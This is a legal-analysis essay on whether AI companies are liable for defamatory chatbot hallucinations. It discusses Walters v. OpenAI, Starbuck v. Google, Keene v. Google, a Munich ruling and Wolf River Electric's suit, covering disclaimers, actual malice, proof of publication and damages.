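The court's first ground was that the output had no defamatory meaning. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) gives the Georgia test as whether readers could reasonably understand the statement "as describing actual facts about the plaintiff". The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the output that way. He had read that ChatGPT could not open the link and that its knowledge ended before the lawsuit began, he had seen OpenAI's warnings, and he had the real complaint to compare with the output.

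The message about the knowledge cutoff came in reply to a question asked after the accusation. The court could still count it because, as Quinn Emanuel note, the standard allows the reader "time for reflection". Riehl took about ninety minutes to establish that the output was untrue.

The court also relied on Riehl's disbelief. This is somewhat surprising, since a judge on summary judgment must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the party opposing the motion. Testimony that Riehl was "clearly suspecting" Walters seems like something a jury could have weighed.

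The second ground was that Walters had not shown fault. Georgia law judges negligence by what a reasonable publisher with the normal skill of the profession would do, and Walters offered no evidence of that standard. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led its industry in reducing false output, and no witness for Walters contradicted him. Walters argued that releasing a system known to invent facts was itself negligent. The court replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error however much care it took, which is strict liability, not negligence.

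Judge Cason added that Walters was a public figure, at least on gun rights, and therefore had to prove actual malice. His radio programme reached 1.2 million people in each fifteen-minute segment. Walters had objected that the accusation concerned embezzlement at the foundation, and that there was no public controversy about this until ChatGPT's output created one. He argued that a defendant cannot turn someone into a public figure by creating the controversy. The objection has some force, but Walters would have lost even if the judge had accepted it, because he had not proved negligence either.

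The third ground was damages. Walters testified that he was not claiming any harm. Georgia law presumes harm from a false accusation of crime, but the court held that his admission rebutted the presumption. He could not get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia requires before such a claim. Walters had argued that a request would have been pointless, since Riehl already knew the truth and nobody can retract an answer from a finished chat. Both presumed and punitive damages would also have required actual malice, because the court considered the subject to be of public concern.

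### One sceptical reader and ordinary users

Each ground was enough to end the case, so OpenAI would have won even if its warnings had carried no legal weight. Other courts do not have to follow a Georgia trial court. But this is the most detailed ruling on the question so far, and deployers will cite it.

How much Walters v. OpenAI helps AI companies depends on how much of the court's reasoning was specific to Riehl, the ChatGPT user in that case. Suppose an employer asks a chatbot about an applicant for a bookkeeping job, and it answers that a former employer sued her for embezzlement. The employer has never met her, has no court papers to check the answer against, and may never have caught the chatbot in a mistake. If the chatbot searches the web, as many now do, it also won't display a warning that it lacks internet access. Of the court's reasons, only the general warnings would still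 apply.

The wording of the order favours a narrow reading. It refers to "a reasonable user like Riehl", who knew from experience about fictional answers. It also says that such a user would not have believed the output "without attempting to verify it". This is an odd reason for finding that the output made no factual claim, because people verify statements that might be true.

Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, also stresses that the court did not create a general test of the "reasonable AI user". She expects its assumption about readers to become harder to defend as people come to trust AI systems and use them at work, regardless of disclaimers. She thinks a claim like Walters's would probably be hard to win in England for a different reason, because one reader who did not believe the accusation is poor evidence of serious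 harm. An English court could therefore reach the same result without deciding what effect a disclaimer has.

Robby Starbuck's suit against Google involves less sceptical readers. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Delaware judge Adams (2026) summarises his allegations. Starbuck alleges that one person told him they believed a false claim that he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and that a woman asked him whether accusations of assault she had seen in a Google AI tool's output were true. Google told the court that its AI products carry a disclaimer. But for its motion to dismiss, it assumed that AI output can be defamatory and argued instead about publication, actual malice and damages. The court denied the motion on 24 July 2026.

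Click rates give some evidence of whether ordinary users check what they read. For *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025), the Pew Research Center analysed the browsing records of 900 American adults from March 2025. Users clicked a link inside the AI summary in 1% of visits to results pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

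The comparison is observational, and the searches that produce summaries differ from those that don't, so the summary may not explain the whole gap. Most searches also have nothing to do with accusations, and an employer about to reject an applicant may well check more carefully than someone looking up a recipe. Even so, a 1% click rate would make it hard to presume that readers open the cited sources. Click data are little help in estimating how many users notice a warning and remember it when they read a particular answer. The reasoning in *Walters* depends on that question, and the court had evidence about only one user.

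### Whether a warning should protect the speaker

Walters compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not, but". He argued that if such a disclaimer protected the speaker, anyone could safely spread a rumour by adding one. The rule on repetition supports him, since someone who repeats a libel does not avoid liability by expressing doubt about it.

Walters also had a Georgia precedent, *Smith v. Stewart*, about a book sold as a novel. The court held that the test is whether the passages, in context, could reasonably be understood as describing actual facts about the claimant, even if the book is labeled fiction. Walters argued that his own case was easier because OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a research tool, and nobody consults a research tool for fiction.

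OpenAI relied on decisions that give weight to cautionary language. In most of them, the caution was in the disputed statement itself. One publisher had used phrases such as "we believe" and "we do not know", and another had only advised caution about a charity. The closest to a general warning was in a New York case about an investor's report, which carried a disclaimer about the accuracy of all its information. Walters replied that the disputed sentence in that case was not a statement of fact, because it only predicted that an audit "should prove" fraud. The output about Walters stated the accusation without hedging, and the doubt appeared only in notices that were the same for every user and every answer.

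There is also a reasonable case for giving disclaimers weight. Courts read statements in context, and a notice that stays on the screen is part of the context. If warnings never counted, companies would have less reason to give them. A user who has read that a system makes things up about people also has less reason to believe its output than a newspaper reader has to believe a story the editors claim to have checked.

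The American law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, had no sympathy for the lawsuit and thought Walters should have dropped it once he admitted he had suffered no damage. But he wrote that if OpenAI's warnings are enough to defeat liability, "then this litigation genre is moot". Every large chatbot company can easily display similar warnings without making its answers more accurate.

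Goldman was also uneasy about the court's use of industry practice to measure negligence. OpenAI is large enough to set the standard it is judged by, while smaller companies may struggle to meet it. Litigants will also have to spend money arguing about what the industry is and what its standards are. Goldman thought the case was too weak to settle much, and that seems right about disclaimers, because the court did not have to consider what effect a warning has when a reader believes the answer.

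The Munich court (LG München I) considered what a hurried reader sees and rejected Google's argument that users know not to trust AI-generated information blindly and can check the links. It said that the possibility of disproving a statement by further research does not usually free the speaker from liability. German courts already apply this principle to people who read only a newspaper's front page. If a headline is complete and understandable by itself, the publisher is liable for the headline's claim, even if the article inside corrects the impression. The courts treat teasers on websites and apps the same way, and the Munich court saw no reason to treat an AI overview differently.

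It also argued that overviews, which Google presents as a way to save time, would save little if everyone regarded them as unreliable and opened every link. This argument works well against a company that wants users to rely on its product but wants courts to assume that they don't. It works less well against a company that advertises its chatbot as a drafting aid, as OpenAI did when it described the output as "draft language" in its terms.

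The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich court noted that the overviews contained no hint that they might be unreliable, and that users therefore had no reason to check them. Riehl had a warning on his screen throughout. Neither court had to rule on a case in which an ordinary reader sees a warning but believes the answer anyway.

### Three kinds of warning

The Munich judgment repeats a general principle of German law that the circumstances around a statement affect its meaning only as far as its readers could recognise them. American courts also consider context, so in either country it helps to ask what the employer in the earlier example would have seen while reading about the bookkeeper.

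**A general warning in the terms of use.** The employer may have accepted the terms months earlier without reading them, and someone who reads the answer over a colleague's shoulder has not accepted them at all. Under the front-page approach, such a warning should count for almost nothing, since it is further from the statement than an article is from its headline. *Walters* gives a deployer slightly more support, because the court listed the terms among OpenAI's warnings. But the court never considered the terms alone, and Riehl had many other reasons to doubt the answer. Terms can settle who is responsible between the company and its user, but the bookkeeper never agreed to them.

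**A disclaimer under each answer** is the hardest case. A court that read *Walters* broadly would probably rule for the deployer, because the disclaimer mentions people and is visible when the employer reads the accusation. But the same disclaimer also appears under correct answers, so it doesn't help the employer identify the false one.

A statement can do damage even if readers are not certain it is true. An employer who thinks the embezzlement story is probably true, or only possibly true, can quietly choose another applicant. A general disclaimer may lower readers' confidence, but the statement is still a claim of fact about a named person. Under the Munich reasoning, a disclaimer would probably not be enough either, though a German court could distinguish that judgment because the overviews had none. A disclaimer is better treated as one piece of evidence about the deployer's care and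 the harm done than as a complete defence.

The deployer also has to show that users saw the disclaimer. In *Keene v. Google*, another American case, the parties disputed whether there was one. OpenAI could produce screenshots of Riehl's chat with the disclaimer visible, and any deployer that plans to rely on a disclaimer needs a record of what its users saw.

A specific warning beside the claim should carry real weight under both approaches. Suppose the answer says that a woman with the bookkeeper's name was a defendant in an embezzlement case, and that nothing in the sources shows she is the same person. The caution is part of the statement, as in most of the decisions OpenAI cited, and even someone who reads nothing else will see it.

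A disclaimer can still fail. "Unconfirmed reports say she embezzled money" repeats the accusation and leaves a suspicion in the reader's mind. A later answer can also undo the warning. ChatGPT's first reply to Riehl, that it could not read the link, was specific and correct. But the next answers contained a summary of the document and a claim to have read it, and Riehl testified that this was why he stopped believing the first reply.

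A specific warning may also help the claimant establish fault. Walters argued that OpenAI's general warnings proved it knew it was publishing falsehoods. The court was not persuaded, and knowing that some answers will be wrong is different from knowing that a particular answer is. A deployer comes closer to the awareness that actual malice requires if its system marks a particular accusation as doubtful and displays it anyway. Such a system could usually leave the accusation out instead.

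Google's overviews about the Munich publishers later changed in roughly this way. By the time of the judgment, searches for the shop's name and "scam" produced new texts stating that the shop should not be confused with the dubious firm mentioned in similar contexts. The publishers did not challenge them.

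## Judging whether the deployer was at fault

When a newspaper prints a false accusation, the claimant can ask the reporter and the editor what they knew and what they checked. But an accusation generated by an AI system usually reaches a reader before any employee has seen it. Two American rulings from 2026, *Starbuck v. Google* and *Keene v. Google*, deal with how a claimant might still show fault. Both courts let claims proceed without finding that Google had defamed anyone.

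### Whose knowledge counts when no person wrote the sentence

Judge Adams explains in the *Starbuck* opinion that, in American courts, a claimant suing an organisation must eventually prove that the individuals responsible for the publication acted with actual malice, not just that the organisation did. The state of mind must be "brought home" to them, a phrase from *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the 1964 US Supreme Court decision that created the actual malice test. The newspaper had printed an advertisement with errors that its own earlier stories would have exposed. The court held that having those stories in its files did not mean that the staff responsible for the advertisement knew about the errors.

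It is harder to say who is responsible for a chatbot's answer. Engineers train the model, product managers decide where its answers appear, and lawyers or support staff read the complaints. A lawyer may learn from a dentist's letter that the chatbot falsely said the dentist had a criminal conviction, but have no way to change the system. An engineer who could block the claim has never seen the letter. If the law required one person to have both the knowledge and the control, a deployer could protect itself by keeping complaints from its engineers. A court can avoid that result by counting the people who handle complaints among those responsible for the output. Google did not persuade Adams to rule out this approach.

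*Can AI Defame?*, an overview by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists the defence that hallucinations do not result from human choice and so cannot amount to actual malice or recklessness. This is convincing for the first false answer about somebody, provided nobody designed the system to produce it. It is much less convincing once people at the company have learned of the falsehood and left the system running as before, because that is a human choice.

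### Complaints, careless design and strict liability

The most direct evidence of fault is a complaint that the deployer received and ignored. Such a complaint is most useful to American public figures, who must prove actual malice and would struggle to do so for a sentence that no employee had seen. In Reason's *The A.I. Defamation Cases Are Here*, Eugene Volokh thought Mark Walters's suit against OpenAI would be hard to maintain, and noted that Walters did not appear to have told the company about the false statements. The actual malice test is unlikely to get easier soon. According to Techdirt's collection of posts *actual malice*, the US Supreme Court declined in mid-2026 to hear an appeal by the lawyer Alan Dershowitz, who had hoped to overturn the test through his suit against CNN.

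A private claimant can use a complaint to prove negligence, and in Germany a complaint is what makes an indirect contributor liable. But people deny true accusations too, so a denial alone proves little. A complaint is much harder to ignore if it includes something the deployer can check, such as a court docket that doesn't list the alleged case.

A claimant can also argue that the company was careless in designing or releasing the system. In the United States, this argument mainly helps private people, who usually need to show no more fault than negligence. It does not require an earlier complaint, which matters to someone who loses a job over the first false answer. But carelessness is hard to define. Loeb & Loeb report that the court in *Walters* did not accept that releasing an error-prone system is negligence in itself.

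A better-prepared claimant could point to a particular precaution the company had not taken. In *Keene*, Google's overviews allegedly cited a Wikipedia page that did not contain the claims beside the link. A private person in that position could ask why the system displayed a claim about a life sentence without checking that the cited page mentioned one, how much that check would have cost, and whether other companies already ran it. This would be an ordinary negligence argument, because a company that had taken the precaution would not be liable for the errors that remained. The claimant would probably need an expert to make it.

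Public figures have a harder time proving fault based on a system's design. The US Supreme Court held in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) that a publisher is reckless only if it in fact had serious doubts about the truth of the statement, and that failing to investigate is not enough. People at a company can know that their model makes mistakes without having doubted a particular sentence, because they never thought about that sentence. A politician would need more evidence, such as test results showing that the system regularly made up crimes by politicians, along with a decision to release it unchanged. Some courts might find even that too general.

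Under strict liability, it does not matter how careful the publisher was. English law comes fairly close to strict liability, although it has a public interest defence. The defence requires a reasonable belief that publishing served the public interest, and it is hard to see who held that belief about an answer no employee had read. In the Munich case, the publishers did not have to prove what anyone at Google knew, because they wanted only an injunction.

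American law excludes strict liability for speech on matters of public concern, but is less clear about private matters. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit agency mistakenly told five subscribers that a builder was bankrupt, after one of the builder's former employees had filed for bankruptcy. The Supreme Court treated the report as a private matter and allowed presumed and punitive damages without proof of actual malice. It did not settle whether the claimant in such a case must prove any fault. A chatbot's answer to one employer about one job applicant looks like a similar private matter. However, the draft third edition of the Restatement would require fault here too, so a claimant would be unwise to count on winning without proving it.

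### Robby Starbuck's complaints to Google

Starbuck is a filmmaker, journalist and activist. This account of his dealings with Google comes entirely from his complaint, which the court had to accept as true at this stage.

In December 2023 he learned that Bard, Google's first chatbot, was linking him to a well-known white supremacist and would argue for his execution when asked. He posted about it on X, tagging Google, its chief executive and one of its chief scientists, and asked for a correction. A Google employee contacted him the same day. Two months later he posted again, tagging a senior director in Google's AI divisions, who then followed him on X. Two days after that post, the employee who had contacted him wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Earlier that month Google had merged Bard into its newer chatbot, Gemini.

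Google's legal department received letters from Starbuck on 31 July and 12 August 2025. He is suing over 22 statements that Google's AI tools then produced between 14 August and 17 October. Google does not argue that any of them are true. They include claims that multiple women had accused him of sexual assault, that someone had accused him of raping a minor, and that a court had convicted him of violating a restraining order. Four placed him at the Capitol riot, and others involved a nonexistent ex-wife. The last was that he shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment.

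The opinion treats Bard's answers as background, and all 22 statements date from after the merger, although *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, described the claims as being about Bard. The difference matters for fault because the early posts on X concerned an older product and other falsehoods, so Starbuck needs the 2025 letters more than those posts.

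### What the Delaware court decided

Delaware makes it unusually easy for a lawsuit to survive its first challenge. A court dismisses a claim only if no reasonable reading of the alleged facts could support it. Success need only be possible, not probable, and the court accepts even vague allegations if they tell the defendant what the claim is about. *Can AI Libel You?*, by the American law professors Volokh and Bambauer (2026), discusses these "unusually permissive pleading rules". Google argued that defamation claims should face a higher hurdle, but Adams found no Delaware authority for one.

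Neither side gave the court Starbuck's letters, which is the weakness in his case. Google argued that he should have stated their exact contents. Adams replied that Google had not produced them either and was asking the court to assume the worst about what they said. She held it was possible that the letters identified the same 22 falsehoods, that they reached the people responsible for policing the AI's output, and that those people could have acted but did nothing while other users continued to receive the statements. If Starbuck proves this, it will be evidence of actual malice, but any of these claims could prove false once the letters and Google's internal emails are available.

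Google also objected that its legal department is not in charge of what the AI produces. Adams would not decide this without evidence. She thought creating and managing such a system is certainly a team effort, and she found no binding case that required Starbuck to notify the responsible engineers directly. He must still eventually prove that the responsible people acted with actual malice.

Courts infer actual malice from circumstances, since defendants seldom admit it. Adams lists several that can support the inference: making up a story, publishing something so improbable that only a reckless person would circulate it, having a motive to defame the claimant, and refusing to acknowledge or retract a known error. Starbuck's allegation that the AI invented sources also helped him. This reasoning is harder to apply to a chatbot, because a journalist who invents a source knows it is invented,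 while a model can generate a false citation without anyone at the company intending or noticing it. Invented citations seem to be better evidence that the system needed checking than that somebody lied.

Google argued that its warnings to users negated malice, again relying on *Walters*. Adams answered that OpenAI had proved what its user saw, but she did not know how prominent Google's disclaimer was or what it contained. She also noted that Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer would probably be false. Starbuck alleges that he told Google beforehand. A general warning that mistakes happen is a weak reply to that allegation, because it does not correct a mistake the company already knows about.

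The other two holdings were also modest. Adams held that publication to people other than Starbuck could be inferred, partly because two unnamed people had approached him about the statements. She also considered his alleged emotional distress sufficient for damages under the law of both Delaware and Tennessee, where he lives. For trial, Starbuck will need clear and convincing evidence of actual malice, a much higher standard than possibility.

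### A chatbot's account of its own bias

Starbuck also offered the chatbot's own answers as evidence, alleging that they included an admission of a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people Google's executives disagree with politically. According to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*, another answer from Gemini referred to "a specific and dangerous tendency to fabricate information when prompted about Robby Starbuck". A Google spokesperson responded that most of the allegations related to hallucinations and that creative prompting can make a chatbot produce misleading output.

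Google told the court that manipulative prompts had produced the AI's admission that Google had engineered it to defame people like Starbuck. Adams answered that she could not assume the prompts were faulty at this stage, because that would draw an inference in Google's favour. The theory requires the AI to be able to review its own design, learn from it that the admission is true, and report this accurately. Adams called the theory sensational but would not disregard it before any evidence had come in.

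Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, describes this as a theory for proving actual malice and repeats the word "sensational". Clay Calvert, who writes on media law for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, had earlier supported the stricter approach in *Walters*. In AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), he explains that the mere possibility of a mistake does not prove the company knew the specific output was probably false. By that standard, an answer about a general tendency to fabricate would not be enough, even if it were accurate. Proof of deliberate engineering would be different, because people who build a system to invent crimes about a man know the crimes are invented.

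Volokh is more dismissive of the supposed admissions. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI*, he calls them "red herrings" and does not regard them as evidence of the facts at all. In his view, actual malice depends on what Google knew, not what its AI did. He finds the allegation that Google continued after its executives and lawyers learned of the falsehoods much more promising.

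Volokh seems right about this. A language model answers questions about its own design the same way it answers questions about a stranger's criminal record, by generating likely text, which it can do without access to engineering records. Asking it repeatedly whether it is biased makes a confession more likely. The same doubt applies to the AI's statement that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 unique users. A model could give a reliable count only if it had access to usage records, which Google can presumably produce itself.

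A chatbot's admission of bias is weaker evidence of the deployer's fault than the attribution rulings make it seem. Those rulings treat the chatbot's answers as the deployer's own statements, but a company can be responsible for words without having the knowledge they express. For example, a newspaper that prints a columnist's attack on its owner is responsible for the attack, but the column does not prove what the owner did.

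The answers could still be useful as leads, with Google's internal documents serving as the evidence. Starbuck's lawyers would have good reason to investigate if many users got the same account of bias from neutral questions, or if the account contained details that matched those documents.

### James Keene's life sentence

James Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and received a ten-year sentence. In exchange for a pardon, he worked in prison as an FBI informant, gathering evidence against suspected serial killer Larry Hall. His memoir about this became the television series *Black Bird*. His case does not depend on anything a chatbot generated about itself.

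Volokh's post on Reason summarises the allegations and quotes the ruling at length. In May and June 2025, at least four AI Overviews contained claims about Keene that he says were false. Searches for his net worth could return overviews stating that he was serving life without parole, in one version for murdering three women. A search for whether he was still alive returned an overview stating that he was serving the sentence in Butner, North Carolina. The system had apparently confused the informant with the suspect. The remaining overview stated that he was convicted of drug trafficking. Relatives, friends and acquaintances saw two of the overviews about the life sentence.

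Keene complained on 27 May, on 31 May, and again after 27 June. Google allegedly apologised each time and attributed the statements to errors by its AI. If he can prove this, Google will find it hard to argue that it had no reason to doubt the statement about a life sentence.

On 14 September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court for the Northern District of Illinois let the claims over the life sentence go forward. He dismissed the claim about the drug-trafficking overview, presumably because the overview was close to what Keene had pleaded guilty to. Google mainly argued that the overviews were only "starting points" and carried a disclaimer. Keene's lawyer had run test searches that showed no disclaimer, so the judge left that dispute for later.

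Google also pointed out that readers could have checked the linked Wikipedia page. Durkin thought that a citation makes a claim look verified and further research unnecessary. He also distinguished *Walters*, where OpenAI's user had chosen an AI system to produce a piece of work and had received many signs that the result was false. Someone who enters a name and "net worth" into Google, he reasoned, is looking for facts. His view of ordinary readers is more realistic than the one in *Walters*, but he was ruling on allegations, not on evidence about what these readers believed.

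The federal standard for surviving dismissal is stricter than Delaware's, so *Keene* carries somewhat more weight than *Starbuck* on the issues it decided. But both claimants still have to prove actual malice. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Keene is a limited public figure, someone who is a public figure only on a particular subject.

Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October 2026, adding statements from that summer and autumn. On 15 June an overview allegedly repeated that he was serving a life sentence in Butner. Later overviews called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin", and stated that he had received ten years for "a marijuana and weapons conspiracy". Keene says he never sold guns and that nobody ever charged him with a weapons offence. He argues that Google's failure to take reasonable steps over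 seventeen months shows actual malice. Google had not yet answered the complaint when Bot Mutiny reported on it the next day.

### Which falsehoods a deployer has to know about

Suppose the deployer has read a complaint saying that Keene is not serving a life sentence, and its system then states that he is serving one in North Carolina. The wording is new, but anyone who had read and accepted the complaint would know the statement was false. Requiring notice of the exact words would make little sense, because language models often word the same claim differently, and a deployer could receive a hundred complaints about one accusation and still not know about the next version.

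*Starbuck* gives this view some support. The letters to Google's legal department predate all 22 statements in the lawsuit, so they cannot have quoted them. Adams still thought the letters might show knowledge if they had identified the same falsehoods. Her reasoning works only if knowledge of an accusation carries over to later answers that repeat it. But she was only considering a possibility and did not lay down a rule.

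Knowing that a language model sometimes makes errors is not enough to show actual malice. Every deployer knows this, just as every newspaper editor knows that newspapers make errors. If this knowledge were enough, a public figure could sue successfully over any false answer, however careful the company had been, and the test would serve no purpose. The knowledge is more useful to a private claimant, because a reasonable company takes precautions against errors it expects. The claimant must still show which precaution the company failed to take.

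Fault is harder to judge when the system makes a new accusation about someone it has already defamed. If Starbuck's letters mentioned only sexual assault, Google learned nothing from them about whether he had shot a man in a dispute. But the letters might still have given Google reason to distrust anything its AI produced about his supposed crimes. A newspaper editor who learned that a reporter had invented three crimes about the same politician would be reckless to print a fourth without checking. The comparison is imperfect because the editor sees the fourth story before printing it. Still, it suggests that repeated false accusations about one person could support a finding of recklessness when an isolated error would not.

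The new statements about Keene help his case less because he may not have alerted Google to these mistakes. As far as the reports describe his 2025 complaints, he objected to the life sentence and the other statements in the first overviews, but did not tell Google that he had never dealt in guns. "Kingpin" may also be partly a matter of opinion, and a ten-year sentence for a drug conspiracy is close to the truth. Google could argue that these overviews contain different mistakes that it knew nothing about. For the wording about weapons, this argument seems reasonable unless he had complained about that too.

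A deployer can know that an accusation is false and sincerely believe that its system no longer produces it. Newspaper cases seldom raise this difficulty, because an editor who knows that a story is false also knows whether the paper is about to print it. If engineers applied a fix, tested it with several differently worded questions and did not see the accusation again, a later recurrence would be poor evidence of actual malice, though the deployer could still be negligent if the tests were inadequate. If the company only apologized, it would have little basis for believing that the problem was over.

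The James Madison Institute (2025), a Florida think tank, suggests that an AI provider should lose its Section 230 protection only if several conditions are met, including that it fails to correct or mitigate the falsehood within a reasonable time after adequate notice. How much time is reasonable would depend on the system's scale and on what is technically feasible. This test is easier to apply than one based on what somebody in a large company believed. But it disadvantages people who suffer most of their harm before they can complain, such as a job applicant who never learns why the employer chose someone else.

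In Keene's case, the repeated claim about Butner may be more important than the new accusations. An overview allegedly contained that claim in June 2025, and another contained it in June 2026, after Google had apologised. A court would need Google's records of what it changed and tested between the two to judge whether this was malice, carelessness or a failed fix.

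## Showing who saw the statement, what harm it did and what remedy fits

When a newspaper libels someone, copies remain, and the claimant seldom has to find someone who read them. Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, cites a federal appeal ruling that presumes publication when an article appears in a circulating periodical. A chatbot's answer may appear only once, on one user's screen. The person it describes usually has no copy, does not know who received it, and may get a different answer when asking the same question. Mark Walters could not get ChatGPT to repeat the embezzlement story even a day later.

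Publication is easier to prove for some AI text. The Irish broadcaster Dave Fanning sued Microsoft and an Indian news outlet over an article that falsely said he was on trial for sexual misconduct. According to PPC Land, the outlet had produced the article with an AI chatbot, and it appeared with his photograph on MSN, Microsoft's news portal. Fanning can prove publication much as he would against a newspaper.

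OpenAI has argued that a ChatGPT answer is not a publication. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, the company reasons that ChatGPT is only "a private drafting tool" because OpenAI's terms give users the rights to their output and make them responsible for it. The Georgia court preliminarily rejected OpenAI's arguments in January 2024 and let the case proceed. Owning a text does not change who wrote it or who has read it. The argument is especially weak for search summaries, because someone looking up a builder is not drafting anything.

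### What screenshots, witnesses and server logs can prove

A screenshot proves what one person saw at one time. It is most useful if it includes the date, the question and any earlier messages, because the deployer may say that the user provoked the falsehood. Google said this in Robby Starbuck's case, according to Brittain (2025) of Reuters. If the claimant took the screenshot, it does not show that anyone else received the text. Saving the web address of a search adds little, because opening it runs the search again and may produce a new answer.

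A claimant can call a witness to show that someone else read the statement. Ideally the witness found it independently, because if the claimant asked friends to run the search, the deployer can object that the claimant invited the publication. Google complained that Starbuck's suit "fails to name a single person who was actually misled". Adams did not require names at this stage. She also noted that the test under Delaware law is whether a recipient would understand the statement as defamatory, and that proof they believed it is not required. But Starbuck's lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that the two people who had approached him would eventually have to give evidence, and that this would probably be a problem. They will also need to remember when they saw the statements. If it was before Starbuck's letters reached Google's lawyers, their evidence could prove publication without helping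 him show that Google knew.

James Keene's amended complaint goes further and names people who allegedly saw the same or similar results, according to Bot Mutiny. The word "similar" could be a problem, because someone who saw only the claim that he was a drug kingpin cannot prove that anyone saw the claim about a life sentence. The complaint also states that the overviews were "accessible to tens of millions of users daily". That may describe Google's audience, but very few of those users would have searched for Keene.

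The deployer's server logs could settle much of this, since they may record which answers the system sent, when, and to how many users. An American claimant can demand the logs in discovery, when each side has to hand over relevant documents, but usually has to survive a motion to dismiss first. Adams thought that requiring details about each recipient at the start would force claimants to carry out discovery before it had begun.

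Starbuck got past that stage partly because the chatbot had given a count of the users who received falsehoods about him. Google objected that he wanted the court to believe this one answer after arguing that the AI routinely made false statements about him. Adams replied that the system might track its users, and inferred that at least some of them had received the statements in the lawsuit. At trial, Starbuck will need the logs or witnesses to show who received them.

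Logs are incomplete evidence too, because they show that a server sent an answer but not that the user read it or acted on it. A deployer may delete them under its normal retention rules, so anyone considering a lawsuit should use the first letter of complaint to ask the deployer to preserve them.

### Wolf River Electric's evidence against Google

A customer who cancels a contract and cites the statement as the reason can prove both publication and harm. Wolf River Electric, the Minnesota solar company, says it has several such customers. Its *Summons* (2025) includes its original complaint, which contains allegations no court has tested.

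Employees found the false claim on or around 2 September 2024. The complaint quotes six AI Overviews for different searches, including some that Google's autocomplete suggested, such as "Wolf River Electric lawsuit". Some overviews stated that the Minnesota attorney general had sued the company in 2022, and another dated the lawsuit to March 2024. One listed Wolf River among companies the state had sued, then mentioned court judgments that had returned over $300,000 to consumers. The attorney general did sue other solar firms and lenders in both years, which probably explains the error.

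The first overview cited four sources: the attorney general's 2022 announcement, a local news report about it, a Minnesota Star Tribune article about hidden fees in solar sales, and a customer review. According to the complaint, none of them mentions a state lawsuit against Wolf River, and the announcement and the local report do not mention the company at all. The complaint does not say whether the Star Tribune article or the review mentions the company, but PPC Land reported that none of the sources named it. This could affect the damages, because if the article or the review criticised Wolf River, Google can argue that some customers left because of that criticism, for which it owes nothing.

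The complaint describes four lost customers in detail:

| Date in 2025 | Reason the customer allegedly gave | Business lost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Lawsuits appeared when he googled the company | $39,680 contract |
| 4 March | Online research showed that the attorney general was suing | $26,400 proposal |
| 5 March | Google's claims about a lawsuit, despite reassurance from the chief executive | $150,000 contract |
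| 11 March | "Several lawsuits in the last year" with the attorney general's office | $174,044 in solar and lighting projects |

The three customers who cancelled agreements account for about $364,000. The fourth had only received a proposal, and might have declined it anyway.

On 5 March a customer sent a sales representative a screenshot of the overview, which is excellent proof that someone outside the company had seen it. But the complaint does not make clear whether this was the customer who cancelled the $150,000 contract that day. The customer who left on 11 March was a non-profit organisation that does not mention Google in its quoted words. It could have heard about the supposed lawsuits from a competitor, or on Reddit, where a user had written on 27 February that the attorney general was suing Wolf River. Wolf River alleges that the competitors and the Reddit user had relied on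 Google. If it can prove this, Google may still be responsible, because American law can hold the first publisher liable for repetition it should have expected.

Some overviews also suggested that dissatisfied customers contact the attorney general. Wolf River says that several did so at Google's direction. If so, a false report of a state lawsuit led customers to complain to the office that could file one.

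### How much Wolf River says it lost

In its complaint, the company seeks more than $50,000 on each of three defamation counts. This is standard wording in Minnesota and does not cap the claim. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes a letter, served with the complaint on 14 March 2025, that put the company's 2024 losses at $24.7 million. On 3 June the company estimated its damages at about $110 million to $210 million.

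Reports of the case do not explain how Wolf River calculated either figure. The $24.7 million is for 2024, so it cannot include the four lost customers, who all left in March 2025. PPC Land reports that sales staff had noticed cancellations late in 2024, so Wolf River may have other customers to call as witnesses. Otherwise the company would have to compare its sales with what it could have expected without the overviews, and Google would point to everything else that affects demand for solar panels. The price of a lost contract also overstates the loss, because the company did not have to buy and install the panels. The June estimate may include future sales or the value of the brand, which are even harder to prove.

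Google moved the case to federal court on 9 June 2025, six days after receiving the higher estimate. In January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan ruled that this was too late. Federal courts can hear such disputes between citizens of different states only if more than $75,000 is at stake, and a defendant has thirty days to move a case once it learns that the case qualifies. Google had learned this from the March letter, so Bryan sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts. He used the company's figures only to decide whether Google had met the deadline and did not assess whether they were right. No ruling on the merits had appeared by early December 2026.

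The Volokh Conspiracy considers the case much stronger than some earlier ones, because Wolf River is apparently not a public figure and seems to have evidence of real economic loss. Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models* reports that four Wolf River officers, whom some overviews allegedly named, have joined as claimants. They may be able to claim for distress, which a company cannot suffer.

### Who can sue without a traceable loss

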